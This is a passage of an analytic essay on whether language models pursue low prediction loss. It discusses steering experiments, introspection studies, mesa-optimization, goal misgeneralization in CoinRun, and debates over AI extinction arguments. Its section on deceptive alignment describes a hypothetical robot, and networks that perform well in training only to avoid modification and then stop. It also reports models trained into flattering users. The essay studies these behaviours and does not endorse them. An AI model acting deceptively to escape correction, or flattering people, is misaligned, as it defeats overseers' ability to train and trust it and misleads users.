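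Language models do give up a little accuracy now to predict better later, but they don't change the text to make it easier to predict. The stored results help the model predict tokens that are already in the corpus. Maxwell's cheese poem is a different case, because the model looks ahead to the rhyme in order to predict the current word.

### Looking for steering in language models

*Steering Behaviour* (2022), by Evan R. Murphy and a co-author, was an early attempt to test directly for non-myopic behaviour. They called a language model non-myopic if it could accept a higher loss on the next token for a lower loss over several tokens. They prompted a model to choose at random between two answers, labelled A and B, one helpful and the other full of insults and false claims. They then compared the probabilities of the two labels. Since the labels themselves are harmless, they reasoned that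 a model which avoided the toxic answer's label must be anticipating the text to come.

Across 1,088 prompts, the base GPT-3 models showed almost no preference on average between the toxic answer and the helpful one. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, leaned away from the toxic answer. That preference almost disappeared in control prompts where both answers were toxic or both were helpful.

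The experimenters later realised that a myopic model could behave the same way. The label already appears next to the toxic text in the prompt, so a model could have learned to avoid that label without anticipating anything. They planned to compare prompts that require only the label with prompts that require the whole answer. Only a non-myopic model should avoid the toxic option more strongly when the answer must be written out. They published before finishing this comparison.

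Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about pretraining. OpenAI had trained most of these InstructGPT models partly on model-written samples that people had given the top rating. Training on samples chosen by their overall rating can reinforce an early token because of what the model wrote after it, which pretraining on existing text does not do. The test also concerned toxic text, which a model may avoid for reasons unrelated to predictability.

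For base models, Murphy and a co-author proposed a better test. In their example, the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training data. An ordinary word follows it every time except once, when an odd string of symbols follows, and then a long run of the letter "a". A model that matches these frequencies would give the symbols a probability of one in 10,000, but a model that steers towards easily predicted text would give them a higher probability, because the run of a's is very easy to predict. Murphy and the co-author said they would be surprised if GPT-3 steered this way.

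No direct follow-up study appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, so the case that base models don't steer still relies mostly on reasoning about how training works. Evidence of steering would be hard to interpret. Base models imitate people, and people often say things for their effect, so a model could appear to steer because it was imitating someone who does. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing on material unlike anything in the training corpus, such as an invented language.

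### What a fixed corpus leaves open

The fixed-corpus argument shows that pretraining does not select for influencing text, but it doesn't show that the model has no goals. Gradient descent removes skewed forecasts that raise the loss on training text. If a network could detect when its forecasts might affect something, and skewed them only then, it would never skew them on a fixed corpus, and its loss there would be the same as that of a network that never skewed them at all. Byrnes wrote in 2019 that if a system stumbled on such a forward-looking strategy, further training would be just as likely to discard it at random. That is a reason not to expect the strategy, but it doesn't rule it out.

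*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes how a model might come to steer events toward more predictable outcomes. The model could learn from purely historical data and then be deployed where it knows that its forecasts affect events. Its training would contain no example of what to do there. If it had come to choose its forecasts by their expected score, it would now have a reason to steer, because the usual scoring rules give better scores when outcomes are more predictable. With prediction loss, even a perfect forecaster has an average loss of 0.693 nats when two outcomes are equally likely, but only 0.325 when one of them has a probability of 0.9. The fixed corpus does not determine whether a network chooses its forecasts in this way. It constrains goals unrelated to prediction even less, since a network could have such goals and predict the corpus just as well.

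## Can a running model observe its own loss, and does it matter?

A lack of evidence about its own errors wouldn't rule out that a deployed model chooses its forecasts for their score. A common argument holds that the model can't be trying to lower its loss, because the loss exists only during training and the network never receives it. Those premises are roughly right, though a running model gets more evidence about its errors than they suggest.

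### What training leaves behind

Training changes the network's weights without giving it the loss or the gradient as an input. Sam Ringer's post *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes the same arrangement in reinforcement learning by imagining that the model is conscious. The model wakes up with no memories, takes some actions and falls unconscious without ever seeing the reward. Then it wakes up again, still with no memories, but slightly more likely to take certain actions.

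Past losses affected the weights but are not recorded in them. If a programmer had simply typed in the two-weight model's final weights, 0.5 and −0.5, the network would behave identically. A large network can sometimes recite passages from its training text, but reciting a passage does not reveal the loss the network had on it.

### "Undefined after training"

In the discussion of *Implications of GPT-2*, Gurkenglas objected that the loss function is undefined after training. When a model writes a reply, there is indeed no correct next token to compare its prediction with.

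However, much of what a deployed model reads is text that somebody else wrote. Suppose a user pastes in a letter of 500 tokens and asks for a summary. At each position in the letter, the network does most of the computation needed to predict the next token, even if the program skips or discards the final probabilities. The actual next token is already in the prompt, so the loss on the letter is well defined. Gurkenglas's point therefore holds only for the model's reply.

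The network can also make a rough version of this comparison itself, using the results it stored at earlier positions. It cannot read the previous position's logits, which are computed only after the last layer, but the results from slightly earlier layers often already contain much of the prediction. If the network predicted "orange" after "Cheddar is" in Maxwell's cheese poem and then reads "marigold", it has access to both the new token and traces of its prediction.

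### Surprise at other people's text

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for a signal of this kind in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. They grouped the model's internal states by surprise, meaning how improbable the latest token was under the model's previous prediction, and averaged each group. The averages lay along a curve in order of surprise, both in the base model reading web text and in the assistant version reading its own replies.

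The researchers then pushed the internal states towards the average for high surprise without changing the text. The model's next prediction became more spread out, and it became more concentrated when they pushed towards low surprise. This shows that the network uses the signal, though part of it may track word rarity rather than the network's own error, since rare words are usually surprising.

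Real tokens had a similar effect. Write *S* for the surprise of a token, which is the prediction loss at that one position, *H* for the entropy of the prediction before the token appeared, and *H′* for the entropy of the next prediction. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a roughly linear relationship:

$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so that *H* is 0.325 nats. The likely token would have a surprise of 0.105, making the fraction on the right −0.68 and lowering the next entropy. The unlikely token would have a surprise of 2.303, making the fraction about 6.1 and raising the next entropy. The slope *a* was similar in the base model and the assistant version. The constant *β* was near zero on web text but strongly negative when the assistant version began a reply in a chat, so entropy fell there even after a token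 exactly as surprising as expected.

Pretraining can teach a network to track its own prediction errors because they help it predict later text. If an author misspells one word, more misspellings are likely, so a network that then spreads its predictions more widely will do better on the rest of the text. Gradient descent strengthens whatever computation achieves this. The network can use its last error as evidence about the author without preferring small errors to large ones.

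### Surprise at the model's own text

When the program draws a token from the model's own probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy of those probabilities. For two possible tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, this average is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.325 nats.

This is true however bad the probabilities are. If A and B are equally likely, a model with this skewed forecast has an average loss of 1.204 nats on real text, while its average surprise at its own output is still 0.325 nats. The difference of 0.879 nats comes from its mistaken forecast, and the model can't detect the mistake without outside text, however much of its own output it reads.

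The equality also assumes that the program uses the probabilities unchanged. Many programs apply a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens them before the draw. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, so 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.988 and 0.012. The output then has an average surprise of only 0.132 nats under the model's original probabilities. Asvin G. and Lindsey saw the effect of this in the base version of Llama, whose predictions became steadily more confident as it generated text at low temperatures. At a temperature of 1, the entropy of its predictions stayed about level.

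A model's own text may look different to it from other text, though the difference doesn't measure accuracy. To test this, Asvin G. and Lindsey gave five assistant models the same 20 prompts and had each model read all the replies. Every model predicted more confidently when reading its own replies than when reading any other model's. The gap was about zero in models with around 2 billion weights and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with around 70 billion. The base version of Llama showed no gap.

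In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released copies from several stages of training, the gap first appeared after instruction tuning, and only when the text was in the assistant's turn of a conversation. This surprised the researchers, because instruction tuning uses fixed replies, so the model never reads its own output. They suggested that training on assistant replies makes the model more confident in that role, and that this confidence then reinforces itself by making the model's own replies less surprising. A follow-up, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), likewise treats low entropy as a mark of the assistant's own continuations and high surprise as a mark of text it would not have written.

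### What models can report

A network can use a signal without being able to report it. Researchers often test self-recognition with a prefill, text that someone else inserts as though the model had written it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted statements that contradicted a model's usual preferences, such as favouring blockbuster games when it normally chose indie ones. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. With the most helpful prompting, it caught 95% of insertions into its reasoning. Mismatched style was one of the main cues, and a model can detect that without using its earlier predictions.

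Models have done worse on other tests. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) calls self-recognition contested and cites an evaluation in which ten models rarely did better than chance.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found more direct evidence that some models consult their earlier states. Lindsey asked a Claude model for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, adding the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's processing of the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the forced answer did not have this effect, so the model seems to have checked what it had been about to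 say. Lindsey calls such abilities highly unreliable in current models.

Llama has a surprise signal that tracks how wrong its last prediction was, but it apparently doesn't use that signal when asked whether the words in its answer were its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this by asking Llama to think of a food and later report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. When the prefill was about haggis, Llama usually reported it correctly. The researchers then replaced the stored results for the question with those from a prompt that explicitly asked about haggis, and Llama stopped reporting the prefill. Transferring only the part of this change along the directions for surprise and entropy did not affect the report. Transferring the rest had the full effect.

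Models are also poor at stating their own probabilities without special training. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study that compared models' stated judgments, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities they gave to the sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, tried to train this ability directly. One training question asks what probability the model gave, at a particular word, to the token that actually came next. The negative logarithm of the correct answer is the loss at that position, so the question is very close to asking the model for its own loss. Other questions ask about the entropy of a prediction or which internal components were active. Geiping found that models could learn a range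 of such reports without losing other abilities. The correct answers must be computed from the current model, because each update changes the probabilities. A model trained on outdated answers could learn only to guess from the text.

Models do not normally observe their loss, but nothing in principle prevents it. A model with access to a computer could run a program that measures its loss on some text and read the result.

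### Designs that compute a loss during use

Some systems also keep training while people use them. In dynamic evaluation, a technique older than GPT-2, a program runs the model on a stretch of text, computes the loss and takes a step of gradient descent before moving on. Test-time training is a more recent name for a broader family of such methods. If the program updated the weights after each paragraph of the pasted letter, the model would predict the later paragraphs better because it had adapted to the writer's vocabulary.

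The loss is then defined in deployment and affects what the model does. But the work is divided between the network and an outside program in the same way as in ordinary training.

That division doesn't hold in designs that build the update into a layer. Such a layer has its own small set of weights, which it adjusts by gradient steps as it processes text. Its loss typically measures how well those weights can reconstruct information from the text so far, not how well the whole network predicts the next token. A running network of this kind does calculate the gradient of a loss and adjust weights to reduce it. But the layer applies the same fixed arithmetic to every token. It doesn't compare possible outputs and choose one for its effect on the loss, so, like the training program, it lacks a goal in the sense used here.

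### Which loss would the model want?

The missing right answer also makes it unclear what a deployed model would want if it wanted low loss. The LessWrong user who asked in 2021 what GPT-3's base objective was had run into this problem. Besides the three answers already described, the user considered a fourth, which covers only the text GPT-3 happened to see, in the same proportions.

On the training text these answers hardly differ, but they come apart on a prompt from outside it. Suppose someone gives GPT-3 the opening of a news story dated 2026:

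| Candidate objective | What counts as a good prediction here |
|---|---|
| Predict the next word | Whatever the story really says next |
| Predict it as if reading typical internet text from 2019 | Whatever a page from 2019 with this odd opening would say next |
| Predict it as if reading a random sample of the training data | Undefined, because the opening never occurs in the data |
| The same, but only for text that GPT-3 actually saw | Undefined, for the same reason |

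A model with the first objective as its goal would use everything it could work out about 2026, while a model with the second would write as though the story were a hoax or science fiction.

One participant accepted that there is no fact about which training signal GPT-3 received on text it never trained on, but didn't think this was a problem. People can still ask what signal it would have received if it had trained on the text. That works for the news story, which has a real continuation, but for a reply that nobody has written, someone would first have to decide what the correct reply is.

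Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who helped coin the term "base objective", replied that this was the wrong question and proposed asking instead for GPT-3's "training story", an account of what kind of model the developers hope to get and why training should produce that model rather than another. In Hubinger's view, most of the optimism about language models rested on the hope that they would generalize in some better way than by optimizing predictive accuracy. If so, the warning that a model might not pursue predictive accuracy is correct but not very useful, since few people wanted models to pursue it.

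The questioner worried that developers would use training stories to tell themselves "happy fairy tales", and tried to rescue the old terms by suggesting that the base objective might be a bit ambiguous. On this view, anyone who expects a model to maximize predictive accuracy should have to say which kind, and training might still have produced a model that pursues a different kind. This seems right, and it is a problem for the literal view, because low loss on the training text is compatible with several different goals. We can't tell from it which of them a model has, if it has any.

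On the most literal reading, the model cares about the number that the training program calculates. In reinforcement learning, that number is a reward, so once people stop updating the weights, the model has a motive to convince them to start again. Prediction loss gives no such clear motive, because the model would want less of it. If the model cares about its total loss, ending training is as good as predicting perfectly, since neither adds to the total. If it cares about its average loss, the average over no tokens is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

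### Wanting without observing

Ringer thought it obvious that a model trained by reinforcement learning would not learn the goal of getting more reward, because "The model doesn't even see the reward!" The same reasoning would rule out a goal of low loss. But people often want things they will never observe. A parent who writes a will wants the children to live comfortably afterwards and chooses its terms for that purpose, but will never learn whether they did. Acting for such a goal takes some idea of the outcome and some expectation about which choices lead to it.

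A language model can represent prediction loss without ever seeing its own, because its training text includes many explanations of how language models work. It could also select its outputs to lower that loss. Whether it does is a separate question, and the absence of the loss value from its inputs doesn't answer it.

Observation affects how a system can pursue a goal. A thermostat needs a thermometer because it works by correcting errors as they occur. A system without feedback has to predict the effects of its actions and can't learn from its mistakes during the run. Some goals are also less likely to arise without observation, because training can more easily tie behaviour to something in the network's input than to a number that never appears there. This is a fair reason to doubt that a model has learned to want low loss or high reward, but Ringer's "obvious" is too strong. Ringer acknowledges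 that training could produce a model with some internal measure of success that closely tracks the reward.

Observing a score doesn't imply wanting a high one either. Decision transformers, a design for games and robotics, take a target score as part of their input and produce actions typical of players who reached it. If the target is low, the model plays badly, so it has no preference for a high score even though the score is part of its input. Geiping's training likewise rewards an accurate report whether the probability was 90% or 2%.

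In the harmful-output scenario from the 2019 discussion of GPT-2, a system's only goal is to minimize the expected loss on its current prediction. Suppose an honest prediction has an average loss of 1 nat. A harmful one has a loss of 3 nats, but would also cause someone to run the network 999 more times on the same input, with the loss arranged to be zero each time. The system can't tell which of the 1,000 runs it is in. If it treats them as equally likely, the harmful prediction has an expected loss of only 0.003 nats. As the commenter put it, the system doesn't care about being run, but once it is running it "wants" to be in a good run.

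In this story the system never observes a loss in any run, but its reasoning doesn't depend on observing one. Whoever stages the extra runs could define a loss, which answers the objection that the loss is undefined after training. Gurkenglas's point about training is a stronger objection. The 999 easy runs never happen during training, so the system would incur a loss of 3 nats instead of 1 every time, and gradient descent would remove the habit.

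The scenario therefore needs a network that reasons like this only after training. The only possible source the commenter suggested for the goal was regularization, a common addition to the loss that penalizes large weights and so tends to favour simpler networks. A network with this goal might be among the simpler ones, but the commenter gave no reason to think so.

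## Why does the same distinction support the worry about learned goals?

The reply to the claim that GPT wants low loss depends on a distinction between what training selects for and what the trained network pursues, if it pursues anything. One of the main arguments for worrying about advanced AI starts from the same distinction. If lowering the loss doesn't make low loss the network's goal, then rewarding helpful behaviour doesn't make helpfulness its goal either.

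### Optimizers that produce optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what it is optimized to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. A bottle cap has a purpose but no goal. It keeps water in the bottle because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

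"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar things for those that score well on an objective it represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, so reliably producing some result isn't enough.

Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and the quantity it improves is the base objective. The network it produces may be like the bottle cap and run no search of its own. If it does run a search, it is a mesa-optimizer (after a Greek word for "below"), and the objective that guides its search is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective training happened to produce in a network that scored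 well. Once training ends, a mesa-optimizer's outputs depend on its mesa-objective and no longer on the base objective.

Developers therefore face two problems. The first, outer alignment, is matching the base objective to what they want. The second, inner alignment, is matching the mesa-objective to the base objective.

Training might produce a search because ready-made rules are expensive when situations vary a lot. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits, and the network will face *N* kinds of situation that each need different behaviour. If all 1,000 bits go into rules, each situation gets 1,000/*N*. Alternatively, training could spend 500 bits on a search procedure that contributes 10 bits of its own in every situation, and spend the rest on rules.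 With 10 kinds of situation, rules alone provide 100 bits for each, and the mixture provides 60. With 100 kinds, rules alone provide 10 and the mixture 15. In general, the best amount of search is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

where *P* is the optimization available in training, *x* is the amount the network does for itself in each situation, and *f(x)* is the cost of producing a network that can do it. The model makes several questionable assumptions, as its inventors say, but it explains why they expected more search as tasks became more varied.

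Text is extremely varied, and much of it records people making plans. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network that can reason about human planning could reuse that ability to plan for itself. But they also note that developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it once, which favours rules worked out in advance over planning while it runs. In 2019 they thought that existing systems did not contain dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether future systems would.

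### Goals that fit the training data

A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere else. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to go to doors or to red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to go to red things would still navigate skilfully, but it would go to the furniture.

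More informative data would not always help, because training scores only the outputs. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and the base objective counts only the light. An agent that wants light and one that wants to press the button will both press it as often as they can. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, so the data is enough to identify the base objective. But the two agents behave identically, so gradient descent does not favor either one.

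Many objectives can fit the same training data, but only some of them would match the base objective on other data, so Hubinger and colleagues conclude that most mesa-optimizers that score well will be pseudo-aligned. This inference is weaker than the examples because gradient descent doesn't pick objectives at random. Its chance of producing a bad objective depends on which objectives are easy to learn, so we can't estimate that chance by counting the bad ones.

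A mesa-optimizer could also score well as a means to a different goal, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. In their example, a robot runs through the same grid five times. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. The first two runs are training, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, training will change its objective to A. The robot therefore reaches B only once if it goes there immediately, but three times if it goes to A during training and B afterward.

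The robot needs to know a lot for this to work. According to Hubinger and colleagues, deceptive alignment requires three things of a mesa-optimizer:

- It has an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights.
- It knows that something is selecting it by a base objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to end.

Language models can easily learn about the base objective from their training text, which gives them the knowledge in the second condition. They can have this knowledge without adopting the base objective as their own goal. The first condition, a long-lasting objective, is harder to meet. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure when training would favour such objectives, and thought it most plausible for tasks where actions have permanent consequences across episodes. Pretraining on existing text has no tasks like that,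 although reinforcement learning on long projects might.

### Four possibilities

The argument applies to any base objective, including prediction loss:

1. Gradient descent changes a network's weights according to how its outputs score on the base objective.
2. Many different internal computations could produce outputs that score well on the training data. Some involve no goal, and the others could involve many different goals.
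3. A good score in training therefore doesn't show which of these computations the network contains.
4. So it doesn't follow that the network wants a good score.
5. For the same reason, it doesn't follow that the network wants nothing, or that whatever it wants is harmless.

People who corrected the literal view of GPT usually stopped at step 4, while the worry about learned goals comes from step 5. For a network with low prediction loss, the steps leave four possibilities:

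| What the network has | Why its loss was low in training | What it may do in new circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | Its computations predict the text well | Continue with the same computations, whether or not they still predict well |
| Low loss as its goal | It selects outputs for their accuracy | Pursue accuracy in new ways, such as steering events |
| A different goal that went with low loss in training | Pursuing that goal also produced good predictions | Pursue that goal even when this makes its predictions worse |
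| A different goal that scoring well serves | It predicts well to avoid modification | Stop predicting well once this no longer serves its goal |

The system Steven Byrnes imagined in 2019, which fills in a blank by choosing the most coherent story, would be an example of the third possibility. The most coherent story is usually an accurate prediction too, but not when the true text is nonsense.

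Step 4 supports the conclusion "GPT has no goals" only if we also assume that gradient descent on text finds computations that predict well without any goal. Janus's Laplace argument doesn't establish this, because it is about what an explanation needs to include, not what a network contains.

The worry also requires more than step 5. Training would have to produce a network that has goals, those goals would have to concern the world beyond the current output and conflict with what people want, and the network would have to be capable enough to act on them. For example, a network whose only goal was to make its current sentence rhyme would be misaligned with the prediction loss, but it would give people no reason to fear it.

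### An agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used the game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to test whether an agent could keep its skills in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

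The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, since agents received it only for reaching the coin. But in the training levels, going right always led to the coin, so the reward favoured going right and seeking the coin equally.

To find out what the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues examined its two parts. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, which helps to train the actor. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, where the coin used to be, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable, so that the agent could either stay beside it, where the critic's estimate was highest, or keep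 going. It went through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the critic had learned to treat the wall as a substitute for the coin, while the actor had learned to go right.

This is striking because the critic is trained to predict reward, which makes it the part of the agent most likely to represent what the reward was for. Yet its predictions were wrong once the coin moved.

More varied training reduced the problem. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. An agent described in *CoinRun* (2023) learned to go for the coin after further practice on levels with moved coins, even though it received no reward information there. A little variety wasn't enough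 in a maze game where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese in the top right corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Another agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward could not have determined whether colour or shape mattered, because the agent had only ever seen yellow lines. In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and they trained where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them.

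"Goal" has a weaker meaning in these experiments than elsewhere in this debate. Langosco and colleagues count an agent as having the wrong goal if it acts capably but appears to optimize something other than the reward. Their formal definition compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some objective and if it were following fixed responses. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the target's old position were goal-directed, compared with 0.067 for random paths. But the researchers generated those paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

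The CoinRun agent might search for moves that take it right, or it might just have a habit of moving right and jumping over things. In the first case it would be a mesa-optimizer, and in the second it would have no goal in the stricter sense. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that they did not demonstrate mesa-optimization. They showed that training with a correct reward can produce competent behaviour aimed at the wrong thing, which is step 5 without any claim about the network's internals.

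CoinRun is also very different from text prediction. Its agent learned from a reward for its own actions in a narrow set of levels, whereas a base model learns from a huge variety of text, with a loss at every token. A rule as crude as "go right" would soon make a base model's predictions worse. But even varied text can't remove every ambiguity, as with GPT-3 and the news story dated 2026.

### Selection can produce wants

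In the December 2022 post *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Sam Ringer uses CoinRun to argue that models don't receive reward, but that training by reward can still give them goals. Ringer describes the post as a rewrite of part of an earlier argument about reward by the alignment researcher Alex Turner.

The CoinRun result is less puzzling if reward is only a means of selecting weights. Reward selects for "move towards the coin" and also for "always move right", so the agent doesn't have to change between training and testing. Ringer had at first thought of reward as something a model wants, which implied that the agent wanted the coin during training and then, mysteriously, wanted to go right when the coin moved.

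People often explain reinforcement learning by saying that a dog learns to sit because it likes the biscuits it gets for sitting. Ringer's alternative is to ask 100 dogs to sit, breed the ones that do and kill the rest. After enough generations, this produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit. The comparison is loose, since gradient descent adjusts one network in a calculated direction instead of choosing among many, but it illustrates how selection can produce a behavior without the animal wanting a reward.

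Ringer applied this to a common argument about models that people train by rating their answers. According to the argument, people can be fooled into giving high ratings, models will exploit this to get more reward, and so models will become deceptive. Ringer thought it mixed up two different dangers:

- People approve of some misleading answers because they don't know enough to spot the problem, and training makes such answers more common. This requires no goal in the model.
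- Training favours a model that chooses its actions by some internal goal closely related to people's approval. Such a model really does want something, and may deceive people to get it.

Ringer had been certain that models would behave well in training for strategic reasons. Afterwards, Ringer thought this could happen, but only if training first produced a model with goals.

The first danger also shows that a model without goals could still cause harm. It could mislead people because training reinforced misleading answers, just as the CoinRun agent can run past a coin out of habit.

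### "Insofar as it is inner-aligned"

Janus knew that the simulator view of GPT depended on what objective the network had learned in training. The summary at the top of "Simulators" calls GPT a simulator "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning that its own objective matches the one it was trained on, which is accurate prediction of text. This excludes networks that have learned some other objective. For example, a network that chose its words to promote a political party might still write convincing characters, but it would not be a neutral rule for how each character's story unfolds.

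The phrase is awkward, though, because Hubinger and colleagues define inner alignment as a relation between a mesa-objective and the base objective. A network with no goals has no mesa-objective, so strictly speaking it can't be inner-aligned. A network whose mesa-objective is accurate prediction would be inner-aligned, but it would also be the agent that cares only about prediction, which Janus rejected elsewhere in the essay. Janus seems to mean something looser, that the network produces the outputs accurate prediction requires and no other aim affects them.

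On that reading, the essay is consistent, but much of its argument depends on the qualifier, because the fixed-corpus argument doesn't show that any particular network satisfies it. Janus also noted that, because training data is limited, many different "laws of physics" might predict the training text equally well but disagree elsewhere. So even a simulator with no goals could follow laws that generalize in a way nobody intended.

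### What evolution can and can't show

Hubinger and colleagues compare gradient descent to biological evolution. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well they and their relatives pass on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, don't make plans or pursue goals. Humans do, but few care how common their genes become, and many decide not to have children. So evolution acted as a base optimizer and produced humans, who are mesa-optimizers with objectives different from the one it selected for.

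The comparison also suggests why substitute goals might be easier to learn. People care directly about food, company and avoiding pain, and caring about these things usually helped their ancestors to reproduce. A child who cared only about fitness would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of having children twenty years later. Giving the child a dislike of pain is much simpler, because the child can then avoid injury without that reasoning.

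Hubinger and colleagues offered the comparison as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can happen, though they did not expect it to survive close scrutiny. It does serve that purpose. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* defends the premise that people regularly trade fitness for other things they value, and treats it as separate from the more disputed claim that an AI with a similarly loose attachment to goodness would lead to a bad future. But we can't infer from one mismatch under natural selection how often gradient descent will produce one.

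The comparison is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI far more capable than people, built with anything like current methods, would kill everyone. Their fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". They expect training to leave an AI with strange preferences that nobody chose or could have predicted, and they expect human extinction to be a side effect of the AI pursuing them.

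Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the chapter. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so evolution produced an urge to hide nuts long before any squirrel could plan for winter. They think gradient descent also tends to strengthen whatever mechanism most easily produces better behaviour right away. They suggest this gave chatbots something like an urge to flatter users, which persists even when a user is losing touch with reality.

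However, flattery is a poor example of not getting what you train for. As Yudkowsky and Soares say, training often reinforced models for flattering users. If people's approval determines the reward and the model learns to win approval, the developers got what they trained for but chose the wrong thing to train, which is a failure of outer alignment. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* likewise blames the training objective when a model endorses a user's delusions.

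### The genome objection

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that evolution and gradient descent are too different for the comparison to work. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains far less information than the brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. Evolution is therefore like training a program that then trains a network, so it isn't surprising if the network differs from what the outer process selected for. Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is closer to how a human brain learns. Quintin Pope had made the same objection to Yudkowsky in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, pointing out that developers train the whole system directly.

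This is a strong objection to using evolution as a forecast, but it doesn't affect the general argument, which doesn't rely on evolution. Even though gradient descent can adjust every weight, it can't distinguish between two goals that produce the same outputs, as with the button and the lamp.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that "You do get what you train for", and give the example of a person raised in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, who will almost certainly think so too. The example is persuasive evidence that learned values can be predictable, but it also illustrates the distinction between a training signal and a goal. Suppose the person learned the rule as a child, partly through other people's approval. As an adult, they object to charging interest, which is different from wanting approval, and they may still object after moving somewhere nobody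 minds it. So an outsider can sometimes predict what a learner will come to value, even though the learner doesn't value the signal that taught it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference between genomes and weights but draw the opposite conclusion from it. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to their book, they put the human genome at about 750 megabytes. They argue that this was too small to hold a complete guide to seeming friendly, so it was simpler for evolution to produce people who really were friendly. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so it can produce a model that writes friendly text without being friendly, just as a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

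That last point is right, but it applies to hostility as much as to friendliness. If a network has room for so many patterns, it may have less need for a goal of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to saying this. They guess that Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that can perform only about 500 steps in a row for each token, was an enormous collection of relatively shallow patterns, though they think later models are less shallow.

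*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes dog breeding as a better comparison, because breeders, like AI developers, choose both the conditions and the traits they select for. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. According to the post, gradient descent should work even better because it makes targeted changes and language models, unlike genomes, can represent complicated ideas such as human welfare. The post also acknowledges that a model could understand what developers want without wanting it, and that a vastly more intelligent dog would probably not be a safe ruler, since it might replace its owners with ones that love it more.

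A language model's ability to represent complicated ideas weakens one reason to expect substitute goals. Early humans couldn't value genetic fitness directly because they had no concept of it, but a language model can have concepts of prediction loss, reward and what its developers intend. Training could in principle give it a goal based on any of these, including low loss, so the second and fourth possibilities are more open to a language model than they were to early humans.

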